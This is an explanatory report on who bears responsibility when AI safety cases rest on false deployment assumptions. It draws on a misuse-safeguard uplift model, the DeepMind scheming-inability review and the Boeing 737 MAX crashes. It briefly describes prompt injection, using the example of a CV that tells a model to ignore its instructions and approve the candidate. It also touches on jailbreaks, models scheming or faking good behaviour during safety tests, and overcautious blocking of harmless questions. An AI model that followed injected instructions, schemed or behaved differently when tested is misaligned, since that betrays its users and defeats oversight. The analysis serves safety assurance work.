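# Who is responsible when an AI safety argument rests on unrealistic deployment assumptions

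## What is a safety argument, and what does it assume about deployment?

A safety argument is reasoning from evidence to the claim that a system is acceptably safe. Engineers have long made such arguments about reactors, aircraft and chemical plants, and the companies that build the most capable AI models have started making them in the last few years. A safety case is a written, structured safety argument for one system in one use and one operating environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. It also quotes the UK Ministry of Defence's definition, which requires a convincing case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

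An argument that a system is safe in one environment does not show that it is safe in another, and developers seldom control where their systems end up. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that it only makes sense to discuss a system's safety in relation to its environment, because that is where all the hazards are. They point out that this is why the US aviation regulator certifies whole aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but never software on its own. A language model that thousands of businesses build into their products is used in far more varied and less well understood environments than an autopilot is.

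Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, break a safety case into four parts: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the conditions under which it is valid. In their illustrative sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more below one in ten million. One of the conditions is that anyone with a free online account can access the model. They want developers to write such conditions down, including any assumptions about how people will use the system.

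### A chatbot that is safe if its users are honest

Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about orders. A very short safety argument for it might run like this:

- Claim: the chatbot will not give a customer's home address to anyone else.
- Argument: it asks each user for a name and order number, and shows only the address that belongs to that order.
- Evidence: in 5,000 trial conversations, staff entered their own names and order numbers, and the chatbot never showed a wrong address.

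The argument works for a shop whose users all enter their own details, but it does not cover an abusive former partner who gets a customer's address from the chatbot by typing in the name and order number from a discarded parcel label. The claim "The chatbot is safe if its users are honest" remains true even then, because a conditional can be true when its "if" part is false. But it doesn't show that the chatbot on the website is safe, because not all of its users are honest.

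Mathematical proof has the same limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a paper on guarantees for AI agents (AI systems that take actions such as making payments), points out that a proof relates a system to a model of that system but does not show that the model matches the world. For example, an agent may provably keep every recorded payment within its budget while the service it pays charges extra fees that are never recorded.

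### Three ways the argument can fail

The shop's argument could fail because its evidence is weak. Perhaps 5,000 conversations were too few, or the staff all wrote in tidy English and real customers do not. It could also fail because its reasoning is faulty, so that the claim does not follow even from good evidence. For example, if the chatbot will also email a receipt showing the address to any inbox the user names, trials of what appears on the screen cannot support a claim about disclosure in general. Or the evidence and reasoning could both be sound, but the argument could rest on a false assumption, as with the parcel label.

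A real safety case can have all of these problems at once. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by "scheming", or covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found. One premise was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do it. The reviewers found only a short, intuitive analogy supporting that premise, and they gave counterexamples. A faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and a botched software release cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither incident involved stealth. The reviewers also found places where nothing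 linked one claim to the next.

The safety case was vague about the deployment environment. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The assumptions could still be true, but an outsider has nothing definite to check. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit by the industry's standards, which suggests that the typical public justification is even harder to check.

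It is useful to distinguish the three failures because they need different repairs. More testing helps with weak evidence but does little for a false assumption, since the testers usually share it. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure to check the software against its specification. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, where engineers describe the environment, look for hazards and decide what the system must do. Their example is the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which the designers had not dealt with the danger of a fault in a single sensor.

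### Five kinds of deployment assumption

A deployment assumption is a condition about users, attackers, deployers or the system's surroundings that must hold for the safety argument to apply.

Assumptions about attackers usually appear in a threat model, a statement of which attackers the developer considers, what they want and what resources they have. The shop's threat model might include bored teenagers and leave out anyone with a parcel label and a grudge. Some AI safety cases go further and put numbers on such assumptions, for instance on how many people will attempt misuse. A few more terms belong here:

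- A safeguard is a measure that should stop people from using a capable model for harm, such as refusal training, a classifier that blocks dangerous requests, or an account ban.
- A red team is a group whom the developer asks to attack the system, so that its weaknesses come to light before others exploit them.
- The scope of a test or a safety claim is the set of attacks and failures that it covers.
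- A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help which its developer trained it or set it up to refuse.
- A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material that a model reads, which the model then follows against its user's wishes.

Unlike a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker, a prompt injection often makes the user the victim. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application. Current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and the text they process, and David C thinks it quite possible that developers will never fully solve this problem. A safety argument that holds only if every incoming document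 is harmless therefore rests on a condition that its author has good reason to doubt.

Other assumptions concern ordinary users, who mean no harm. The shop may assume that customers will ask about deliveries, but one may ask which cleaning products are safe to mix. Trained people operate many of the critical systems that Bloomfield and Rushby have in mind, whereas the public uses products in ways nobody planned. In its glossary, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-ended domains" for settings with a very large set of possible situations, and notes that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every use in them. Some of these cases fall under the legal test of foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the maker's stated purpose that a reasonable maker would expect.

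A developer also makes assumptions about the deployer, the business that puts the model to use. For example, it may assume that the shop will leave the content filter on and will not connect the chatbot to its refund system without further tests. Assumptions like these have failed in industry before. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which released a poisonous gas in 1984, the operating manual required staff never to fill the storage tanks beyond half and to keep the gas cool with a refrigeration unit. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, recounts that the plant did neither, and that when staff switched the refrigeration off they also raised the temperature at which the alarm would sound. AI deployers may not even have written conditions to follow. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit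 and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, observe that developers of the most advanced models do not give customers a safety case for the model which they could build into their own. A deployer without one can break a condition without knowing it exists.

A safety argument also makes assumptions about the systems around the one it covers. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance on diagramming safety arguments, suggests recording as an assumption that one system operates safely given that another is in a certain configuration. For the chatbot, the other system is the order database. If an upgrade makes the database return every order from the same street, the chatbot starts showing neighbours' addresses even though nobody has changed the chatbot.

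The last kind is the easiest to overlook because it concerns the developer's own future conduct. The argument may depend on the developer keeping staff to read abuse reports, or repeating the safety tests whenever it retrains the model. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems, which developers keep changing through retraining and new tools. To account for such changes, Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for a limited amount of improvement in the model, after which the developer must write a new case. The DeepMind case had a more awkward problem because it relied on the model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation. The reviewers noted that such abilities make a product more useful, so the developer would be working to add them.

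An assumption can thus be false from the start or become false later. Slides from the Flight Safety Foundation (2018) apply this distinction to accidents in general. A developer may have been unable to foresee a later change, or may have caused it.

### What the developer disclosed, and what it knew

Assumptions also differ in how much other people could find out about them. If the chatbot's developer tells the shop in writing that the safety argument does not cover impostors, the shop can add a password or decide against the product. AI companies disclose such assumptions inconsistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' published policies for managing severe risks, gave one company 50% for clarity about its assumptions. The company had acknowledged that its safety cases would need many assumptions but had not specified them.

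A developer may leave an assumption undisclosed on purpose or because nobody noticed it. Deployers can't tell the difference from outside, and they can't guard against either. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) treats unnoticed assumptions as an opening for attackers, who have always exploited assumptions that no one wrote down. Dykstra proposes making assumptions explicit, assigning responsibility to particular people, and withdrawing claims when the assumptions under them stop holding.

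Sometimes the responsible company knows that an assumption is false. Bhopal comes close to this. Leveson writes that an audit two years before the disaster found alarms and other safety devices at the plant inoperable or inadequate, and that Union Carbide did not follow up to make sure they were fixed. A chatbot developer would be in a similar position if it had complaints about impostors on file and kept telling shops that the product was safe. A company can also disclose an assumption that it has reason to know is false, for example by stating openly that it assumes honest users when its own logs record many dishonest ones.

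### Who might answer, and in what sense

Several parties are involved with the shop's chatbot. The developer built the model, and the shop is the deployer. The customer whose address leaked is a user, and the attacker is also a user. An assessor, who may be a person or body inside or outside the developer, may have reviewed the safety argument. A regulator may have accepted the argument or may never have asked for one. The responsibility an assessor can reasonably bear depends partly on access. For example, the six reviewers of the DeepMind case worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with the company.

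Arguments over which of these parties is "responsible" often go unresolved because the word has several meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four, which it takes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

| Sense of "responsible" | What it takes | The question for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Having caused the harm | Being a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it | Whose acts and omissions combined to reveal the address? |
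| Being blameworthy | Having caused it by free choice, with foreseeable consequences, and having fallen short of the care owed to others | Could the developer have foreseen impostors, and did it take reasonable care? |
| Holding the duty to prevent it | Having a task, or a moral or legal duty, that goes with one's role | Whose job was it to check who was typing? |
| Owing compensation | In the law of negligence: a duty of care, a breach, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty | Can the victim recover money, and from whom? |

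Several parties can cause the same harm. Here the impostor, the shop that switched the chatbot on, and the developer that built it to trust whatever users typed all did. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as necessary but not sufficient for either blame or legal liability. The law makes at least one exception to the causation requirement. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The standard case is an employer who must pay for an employee's wrong. So knowing that the attacker caused the harm may settle who deserves most of the blame without settling who had the duty to prevent the harm or who should pay for it.

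An assumption can also assign a duty to someone who cannot carry it out. Makers of partly self-driving cars have assumed that the person at the wheel will take over the moment the software fails. Porter and colleagues argue that a role should include only duties its holder can practically perform, and they consider an instant takeover unrealistic. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability. The driver had been negligent, but there were also well-documented engineering failures.

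*What's my role?* also lists ways duties go wrong: nobody assigns them, two parties receive the same one, or nobody tells the party responsible. The duty to check a deployment assumption can fail in any of these ways, since the developer who relies on the assumption is often not the party who could find out whether it is true. If the assumption proves false and someone is hurt, should the developer be responsible for the environment in which people actually use its system, or only for the one its safety argument described?

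## How does one false assumption change the result of a safety case?

A developer's responsibility for a false assumption depends partly on how much the assumption mattered, and most AI safety cases give no way to work that out. Feakins and colleagues find that the vast majority are qualitative. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), includes a formula, so a reader can change an assumption and recalculate the result. The case describes a hypothetical developer and a hypothetical AI assistant that would help people cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The paper doesn't specify the kind of harm, though a few passages mention novices developing pathogens. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute's introduction to the paper, calls the case one path that developers could follow, not the only one.

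### What the developer has to show

The case is a tree of claims. In plain words, and leaving out some of the smaller branches, it looks like this:

- The assistant does not raise a given class of risk by more than a set threshold.
  - It could raise that risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
  - If the safeguards stay on and the developer follows its own policies, that help stays below the threshold.
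    - The developer will correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the rising risk.
    - Its tests give a cautious estimate of the risk one month ahead.
    - That estimate is currently below the threshold.
  - The safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the assistant is available.

A claim holds only if everything indented beneath it holds, so much depends on the claim about novices. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts on which the novice spends more than two weeks. The evidence that only novices matter is expert assessment of the model's test results. Real developers must also consider better-resourced attackers, including the suspected state-sponsored groups in TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts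 to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026). If the assistant helps such people too, the top claim can fail even when every other branch is sound.

The hypothetical developer uses refusal training, classifiers that screen requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, cash rewards for reported jailbreaks, and daily patching. To find out how long an attacker would need to get past these safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfil them, and a grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the assistant without safeguards). Each tester's results form a curve that relates time spent to requests fulfilled. A separate team works out how much time a banned attacker would lose.

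A bored or badly paid red team would make the safeguards look stronger than they are, so the paper sets strict conditions on who the testers are and what they can do. The developer hires contractors for their skill at evading safeguards, pays them a bonus for raising the risk estimate, and drops those who do much worse than their peers. It also runs a public bounty programme that pays only for fulfilled requests. Contractors should not own equity in the company, because shareholders gain if the model looks safe enough to release. Testers get at least the information and resources a novice would have, including a cash budget, other AI models and any jailbreaks sold on black markets. They can also attempt the easiest requests first, which a real attacker often couldn't do. The team that builds the safeguards never sees the test requests in advance.

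These rules should make each tester better than the average novice. But a novice needs no skill at jailbreaking if someone more skilled publishes a method that works, and far more people will look for one after release than before it. For this reason, Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working and searching the internet while the assistant is available.

Another branch of the tree is the claim that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Part of the evidence is that language models do not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That judgement was about the models of 2025, and it could be false for a more capable model even if the safety case stays the same.

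### The formula

Clymer and colleagues turn the red team's results into a yearly risk using an "uplift model". Uplift is the extra expected harm that the assistant adds to what would have happened anyway. The risk in any one situation is:

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

- R is the expected damage per year, in deaths, dollars or any other unit.
- a is the expected number of attempts per year.
- D is the expected damage from one successful attempt.
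- t is the time an attacker puts into an attempt.
- f(t) is the probability density of t, which describes how common attempts of each length are.
- p(t) is the chance that an attempt of length t succeeds.

The integral gives the average chance of success across all attempts, long and short. The success curve p(t) comes in three versions: p_none if there is no AI assistant, p_pre for an assistant without safeguards, and p_post for the same assistant with safeguards. Putting p_post into the formula gives R_post, putting in p_none gives R_none, and the uplift is:

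U = R_post − R_none

The paper's equation for R_none contains p_pre, which must be a mistake for p_none, the term the paper defines for this case. With p_pre, an assistant with safeguards could never have a positive uplift.

Safeguards enter the model as lost time:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here r is the number of harmful requests that the attacker gets answered, Q is the number a novice would make per day to an assistant without safeguards, and E(r) is the total time the attacker spends evading safeguards to get those r answers. So r/Q is how many days the work would take without safeguards. An attacker who would reach a given chance of success after 60 days with an unprotected assistant needs 60 days plus the evasion time to reach the same chance with a protected one. E(r) comes from the red team's results. Experts estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none, and they use tests of the model's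 dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre and Q.

### An invented example

None of the following numbers come from the paper or any real system. Suppose attackers make 20 attempts a year and each success does 1,000 units of damage. Every attacker spends exactly 180 days, so the integral is p(180). Without AI, 1% of attempts succeed. With an unprotected assistant, nobody succeeds in the first 10 days, and after that the chance of success rises by 0.03 percentage points a day. The developer's threshold for uplift is 200.

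The red team concludes that evading the safeguards takes an attacker 120 of the 180 days. After the developer releases the assistant, someone shares a universal jailbreak, which unlocks answers to practically any question and cuts the time needed for evasion to 10 days.

| Situation | Days lost to evasion | Days of useful work | Chance of success | Yearly risk R | Uplift U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
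| No assistant | none | 180 | 1% | 200 | none |
| Safeguards as tested | 120 | 60 | 1.5% | 300 | 100 |
| Shared jailbreak | 10 | 170 | 4.8% | 960 | 760 |

The safety case holds if the safeguards work as tested, but it fails once the jailbreak is available, because the uplift rises to nearly four times the threshold. The model is unchanged, as are the number, patience and skill of the attackers. A much smaller error would also make the case fail. The uplift reaches the threshold of 200 when evading the safeguards takes about 103 days, which would be the true figure if the red team had overestimated by 17 days.

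A developer that reused last year's estimate for this year's model could be wrong by more than the twelvefold drop in the example. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. An expert needed about 40 times as much effort to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer system. A government press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the same change as a rise from minutes to several hours. These figures measure how long an expert takes to find a jailbreak, whereas E(r) covers a novice's whole attempt, so they can't be used directly in the formula. The Institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined.

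### The one-month promise

The developer in the case promises to keep testing and, if an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, to improve its safeguards or restrict access within one month. To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk climbs gradually because attackers still need time to carry out their plans, and it crosses the threshold after three months.

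The paper calls the month arbitrary, and the three months come from example settings. The paper also says a month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause in a few days. The three months start when the jailbreak appears, but the month starts only when the developer identifies the rising risk, so the developer has about two months to notice it. If the jailbreak goes unnoticed in a private chat group for its first ten weeks, the developer can meet its one-month deadline and still act too late.

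The simulation makes three assumptions of its own. It assumes that an assistant whose safeguards have failed behaves exactly like one that never had any. It assumes that how fast an attacker's chances improve depends only on their current chances and on which assistant is available. It also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts, or when. This last assumption looks the weakest, since news of a working jailbreak might prompt people to try.

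### Six assumptions and who could check them

The uplift model rests on six assumptions. Clymer and colleagues say that some of them are false, without specifying which, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They cite expert assessment as support. People outside the company often have the facts that would settle whether the assumptions are conservative.

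| Assumption | How it could be false | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks | AI shortens the work to days | Specialists in the field, and independent evaluators who watch novices attempt harmless versions of the task |
| 2. A fixed number of attempts happen each year, spread evenly | Attempts come in waves, for example after a publicised attack | Police and intelligence agencies |
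| 3. Each attempt is independent of the others | Attackers share methods or work together | Police, and the developer if it can link accounts |
| 4. AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes | AI also attracts new attackers or makes each attack more damaging | Police, insurers and outside researchers |
| 5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would without safeguards | They disguise their questions or take some of them to another model | The developer, from its logs, and rival developers for the rest |
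| 6. Novices need a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more | They automate their requests | The developer, from its logs, and independent evaluators |

There is already some evidence against the fourth assumption. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, which split the risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage done. AI increased the risk through all four, and none of them dominated. The inputs were estimates by human experts and by language models playing experts, and the paper advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. But if the general picture is right and carries over to other kinds of misuse, a model that counts only the attacker's time leaves out much of how AI increases risk.

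In the invented example, suppose the safeguards work as tested but the assistant encourages more people to try. The uplift would pass 200 once attempts rise from 20 to 27 a year. The red team could not detect this, because it measures evasion, which hasn't changed.

### Looking for defeaters

Safety engineers use the word "defeater" for a reason why a safety argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. Unexpected turbulence higher up would defeat that claim.

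*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes defeaters by the part of the argument they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence against the claim itself, such as a novice who succeeded in four days. An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as the red team holding shares in the developer. An undercutting defeater is a reason the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For instance, the red team did need 120 days, but attackers can now buy a jailbreak that wasn't on sale during the test.

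Barrett and colleagues use Bloomfield and Rushby's method, which treats a claim with an unanswered defeater as unsupported, along with every claim above it. One unanswered objection near the bottom of the tree can therefore leave the top claim unsupported. Small doubts also add up. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case required 99.3% confidence in each part. By the same arithmetic, if the six uplift assumptions were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, there would be only about a 74% chance that all six were true. A developer can raise confidence in a claim by supporting it with several separate arguments.

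Their paper includes a checklist for finding defeaters, under the headings of fallacious reasoning, uncertainty about the future, completeness and cognitive biases. They wrote it for cases which argue that a model is unable to help with cyberattacks, but much of it applies more widely. It asks, for example:

- Have you considered insiders, organised groups and low-skilled but persistent attackers?
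- Are the assumptions in your different safety cases compatible with each other?
- Have you looked for evidence against your own claim?
- Have you allowed enough time to fill the remaining gaps?

Asking about organised groups brings up the novices-only claim in Clymer and colleagues' case. Barrett and colleagues also propose a new category, "contextual doubt", for conditions outside the developer's control that affect safety. Most deployment assumptions would fall into this category.

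People who write a safety case want it to succeed, so they may not be the best judges of their own answers. Barrett and colleagues suggest that defeaters be sought first by the team, then by colleagues who did not work on the case, and then by outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. To show why this is needed, they describe a company that has successfully tested its procedure for taking a dangerous model offline, but where there is evidence that staff won't follow it under pressure. The same objection applies to the one-month promise, because the evidence Clymer and colleagues give that the developer will act within a month is the developer's own policy of doing so.

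Defeaters are soon lost if nobody writes them down. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers document defeaters poorly and inconsistently. They propose a standard card for each defeater that records who raised it, what it assumes, where it applies, what risk remains and what should trigger another review. So far they have tried the cards on two case studies.

### The criticism from safety engineers

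Feakins and colleagues think the problem starts earlier, because AI researchers adopted only part of safety engineering practice. In established practice, engineers begin a safety case when they begin developing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI safety cases, including the one by Clymer and colleagues, concentrate on release and cover development briefly or not at all. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aviation, where the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on the fact that it didn't crash in tests.

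They want AI developers to start by identifying hazards and to remove each one if possible, or reduce it if not. A hazard log records what still needs doing. A "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Following British regulation, they say a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. They also sketch a safety argument covering two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, with evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards.

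The complaint that development is neglected applies well to Clymer and colleagues' case. The case starts with a model that already has dangerous abilities and covers only whether the safeguards contain them, although the developer could have filtered the training data so that the model never learned some of the material. The complaint applies less to the period after release, because continuous testing is central to the case.

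A risk owner would also be responsible for finding out whether attempts are increasing. In Clymer and colleagues' case, "the developer" must respond to rising risk, but no particular person has to check for it. The British standard, which Feakins and colleagues prefer, would change the verdict on some systems too. In the invented example, an uplift of 100 is acceptable because the threshold is 200, but under the British standard a developer that could cheaply cut the uplift to 50 would have to do so. (Clymer and colleagues say they expect developers to act in such cases, but their argument doesn't depend on it.) None of this would have improved the estimate of evasion time, though, and a risk owner could approve a false assumption as easily as anyone else.

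### Can a developer just assume the worst?

If the developer in the example had assumed 10 days of evasion from the start, the shared jailbreak would not have changed its conclusion. But the estimated uplift would have been 760, so the developer would never have released the assistant. That would be the wrong decision if no such jailbreak ever appeared and the true uplift stayed at 100. Safety margins also multiply, so a developer that doubles its estimates of both attempts and damage to be careful raises the estimated uplift from 100 to 400 and fails its own test.

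Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies for no reason. Too much caution also burdens users. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*. It kept the blocks on virology, toxicology and other work that could be used for both good and harm. Anthropic was changing its safeguards rather than the inputs to a formula, but a developer that assumes more capable attackers will usually end up blocking more harmless questions.

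It can also be hard to tell which assumption is cautious. A high estimate of how often novices succeed without AI sounds pessimistic, but it makes the assistant look safer. Raising that estimate from 1% to 1.4% cuts the uplift in the example from 100 to 20. For other inputs, experts disagree on the worst plausible value. The nine cybersecurity experts Murray and colleagues consulted differed much more about AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about its effect on the chance of success, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. A model that counts only novices also leaves out trained virologists, however pessimistic its values for a and E(r) are.

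Clymer and colleagues leave it to future work to develop reliable evaluations that are not highly conservative. Until then, a developer could publish the thresholds at which its safety case fails, which in the example are an evasion time of 103 days or, with the safeguards intact, 27 attempts a year. Either threshold could go on one of Gohar and colleagues' cards as a reason to reopen the case. A bounty hunter who evades the safeguards in 60 days, or a police force that counts 30 attempts in a year, would then know that the developer's argument no longer holds.

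## How have aviation, defence and nuclear power assigned responsibility for assumptions?

A developer can publish the point at which its safety case fails without settling who must watch for that point, or who is accountable if nobody does. Aviation, defence and nuclear power have dealt with this problem for decades, and they divide these responsibilities in quite different ways. In two of the best-documented failures, one involving an airliner and the other a military aircraft, several organisations had a part in checking the assumption that failed, and none checked it properly.

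### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. All 346 people on the two planes died. Both planes were Boeing 737 MAXs, which had larger engines than earlier 737s. These engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push it back down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots lost control.

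Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and had rated that hazard "major". The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate aircraft, explains what the rating meant in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). "Major" is more serious than "minor" but less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". It implies that the failure is unlikely and that its effects are limited to reduced control, less redundancy or extra work for the crew. The rating determines how strict the requirements are for the design, the crew's procedures and their training.

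Boeing could rate the hazard as merely major because it expected pilots to deal with it. It told the NTSB that its assumptions included these four:

- Pilots readily recognise an unwanted control input and can counteract it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- Counteracting it takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve any heavy force on the controls, for example by re-trimming (adjusting the tail surface that keeps the plane level).
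- The crew follows the emergency procedures it has memorised in training.

Boeing tested how pilots would respond by moving the tail surface in a flight simulator as far and as fast as MCAS would have moved it. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause this movement. On the real flights, the fault also made the captain's control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Neither Boeing's simulator tests nor its written analysis covered how pilots would cope with all of this at once. This is an undercutting defeater in Barrett and colleagues' terms, because however well the simulator pilots did, they faced an easier emergency.

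The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, which a different crew landed safely. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote, credits a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit. This pilot recognised the problem and told the other two to use two switches that cut power to the tail surface. The captain later reported the warnings but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know the fix. The NTSB found that the pilots responded differently on each of the three flights, and never as Boeing had assumed.

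Nine days after the first crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered that the flight manual tell pilots to use the switches and leave them off, which in effect turned the assumption into an instruction. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches, but the plane still tended to pitch down. The flight data suggest that the power the switches had cut was back on about half a minute before impact, and MCAS activated again. An instruction to the user can make an assumption more likely to hold, but the design depends on it as much as before.

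### What the regulator allowed

Boeing used these assumptions for the flight controls of all its models, not just the MAX, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its flight-test guide, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot "will take immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces. The Jakarta Post (2019) reported that Indonesia's investigators told the victims' families that the assumptions had followed industry guidelines but "turned out to be incorrect". According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

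However, the FAA let manufacturers assume that crews would respond correctly partly because manufacturers also had to show that their controls and warnings kept crew errors to a minimum. Boeing had not examined the combined effect of the alerts, and the FAA's guidance did not clearly explain how to do so. Both organisations were at fault, but only Boeing was well placed to test the general assumption against this aircraft.

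The FAA also lacked the information it needed to notice the problem. After the crashes it set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how MCAS grew from a relatively mild system for high-speed manoeuvres into a much more aggressive one that also worked at low speeds, without anyone adequately reviewing, updating or validating the design assumptions. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group is responsible for evaluating a manufacturer's assumptions about how crews will respond, among other duties. But the FAA had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing's own staff and knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The draft crew manual had described MCAS until someone removed the description, so the FAA board that assesses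 training needs was not fully aware of the system.

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations, all of them to the FAA. It asked the FAA to:

- make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account every alert that a fault could trigger, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed;
- require the same of the manufacturers of all other large aircraft certified in the US;
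- tell foreign regulators about the problem;
- develop reliable methods for validating assumptions about pilots;
- write those methods into its rules and guidance;
- set design standards for systems that show pilots which failure to deal with first;
- require aircraft to have such systems.

In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry reported that existing ways of assessing human error were unsatisfactory. In 2019, manufacturers could still simply assume that people would respond correctly.

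Boeing and the FAA suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House committee's staff took this as evidence against the regulations, since two planes of a compliant design had crashed within five months. The international panel agreed that compliance does not guarantee safety, because rules can't cover every scenario in a complex system. Congress responded in December 2020 with a law that, among other things, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA.

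### Who paid for the 737 MAX?

Investigators found many causes, including the airline's maintenance, but the civil cases over the Ethiopian crash were much simpler. In November 2021 Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition that was a proximate cause of the families' losses, as AviationPros reported. It also agreed not to blame the pilots or anyone else. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021) made Boeing liable for all proven compensatory damages and dismissed the participating families' claims against the supplier that made the sensor and the one that wrote the software to Boeing's specification.

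In return, Boeing avoided punitive damages. Because the parties settled the question by agreement, no court ruled on whether a manufacturer is liable for an assumption its regulator had approved. Juries have decided only how much each family should receive. Fortune (2026) reports verdicts of $28.45 million and $49.5 million, and Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* reports a third. Boeing has settled nearly all the other claims.

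In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about changes to MCAS. The case concerned this alleged deception, not the safety assumptions more broadly. Boeing admitted responsibility for the employees' acts in a deferred prosecution agreement. The trial court later held that the conspiracy had directly and proximately harmed relatives of people killed in the crashes, so they were legally crime victims. Under that ruling, misleading a regulator about a safety argument can count as harming the people who rely on that argument.

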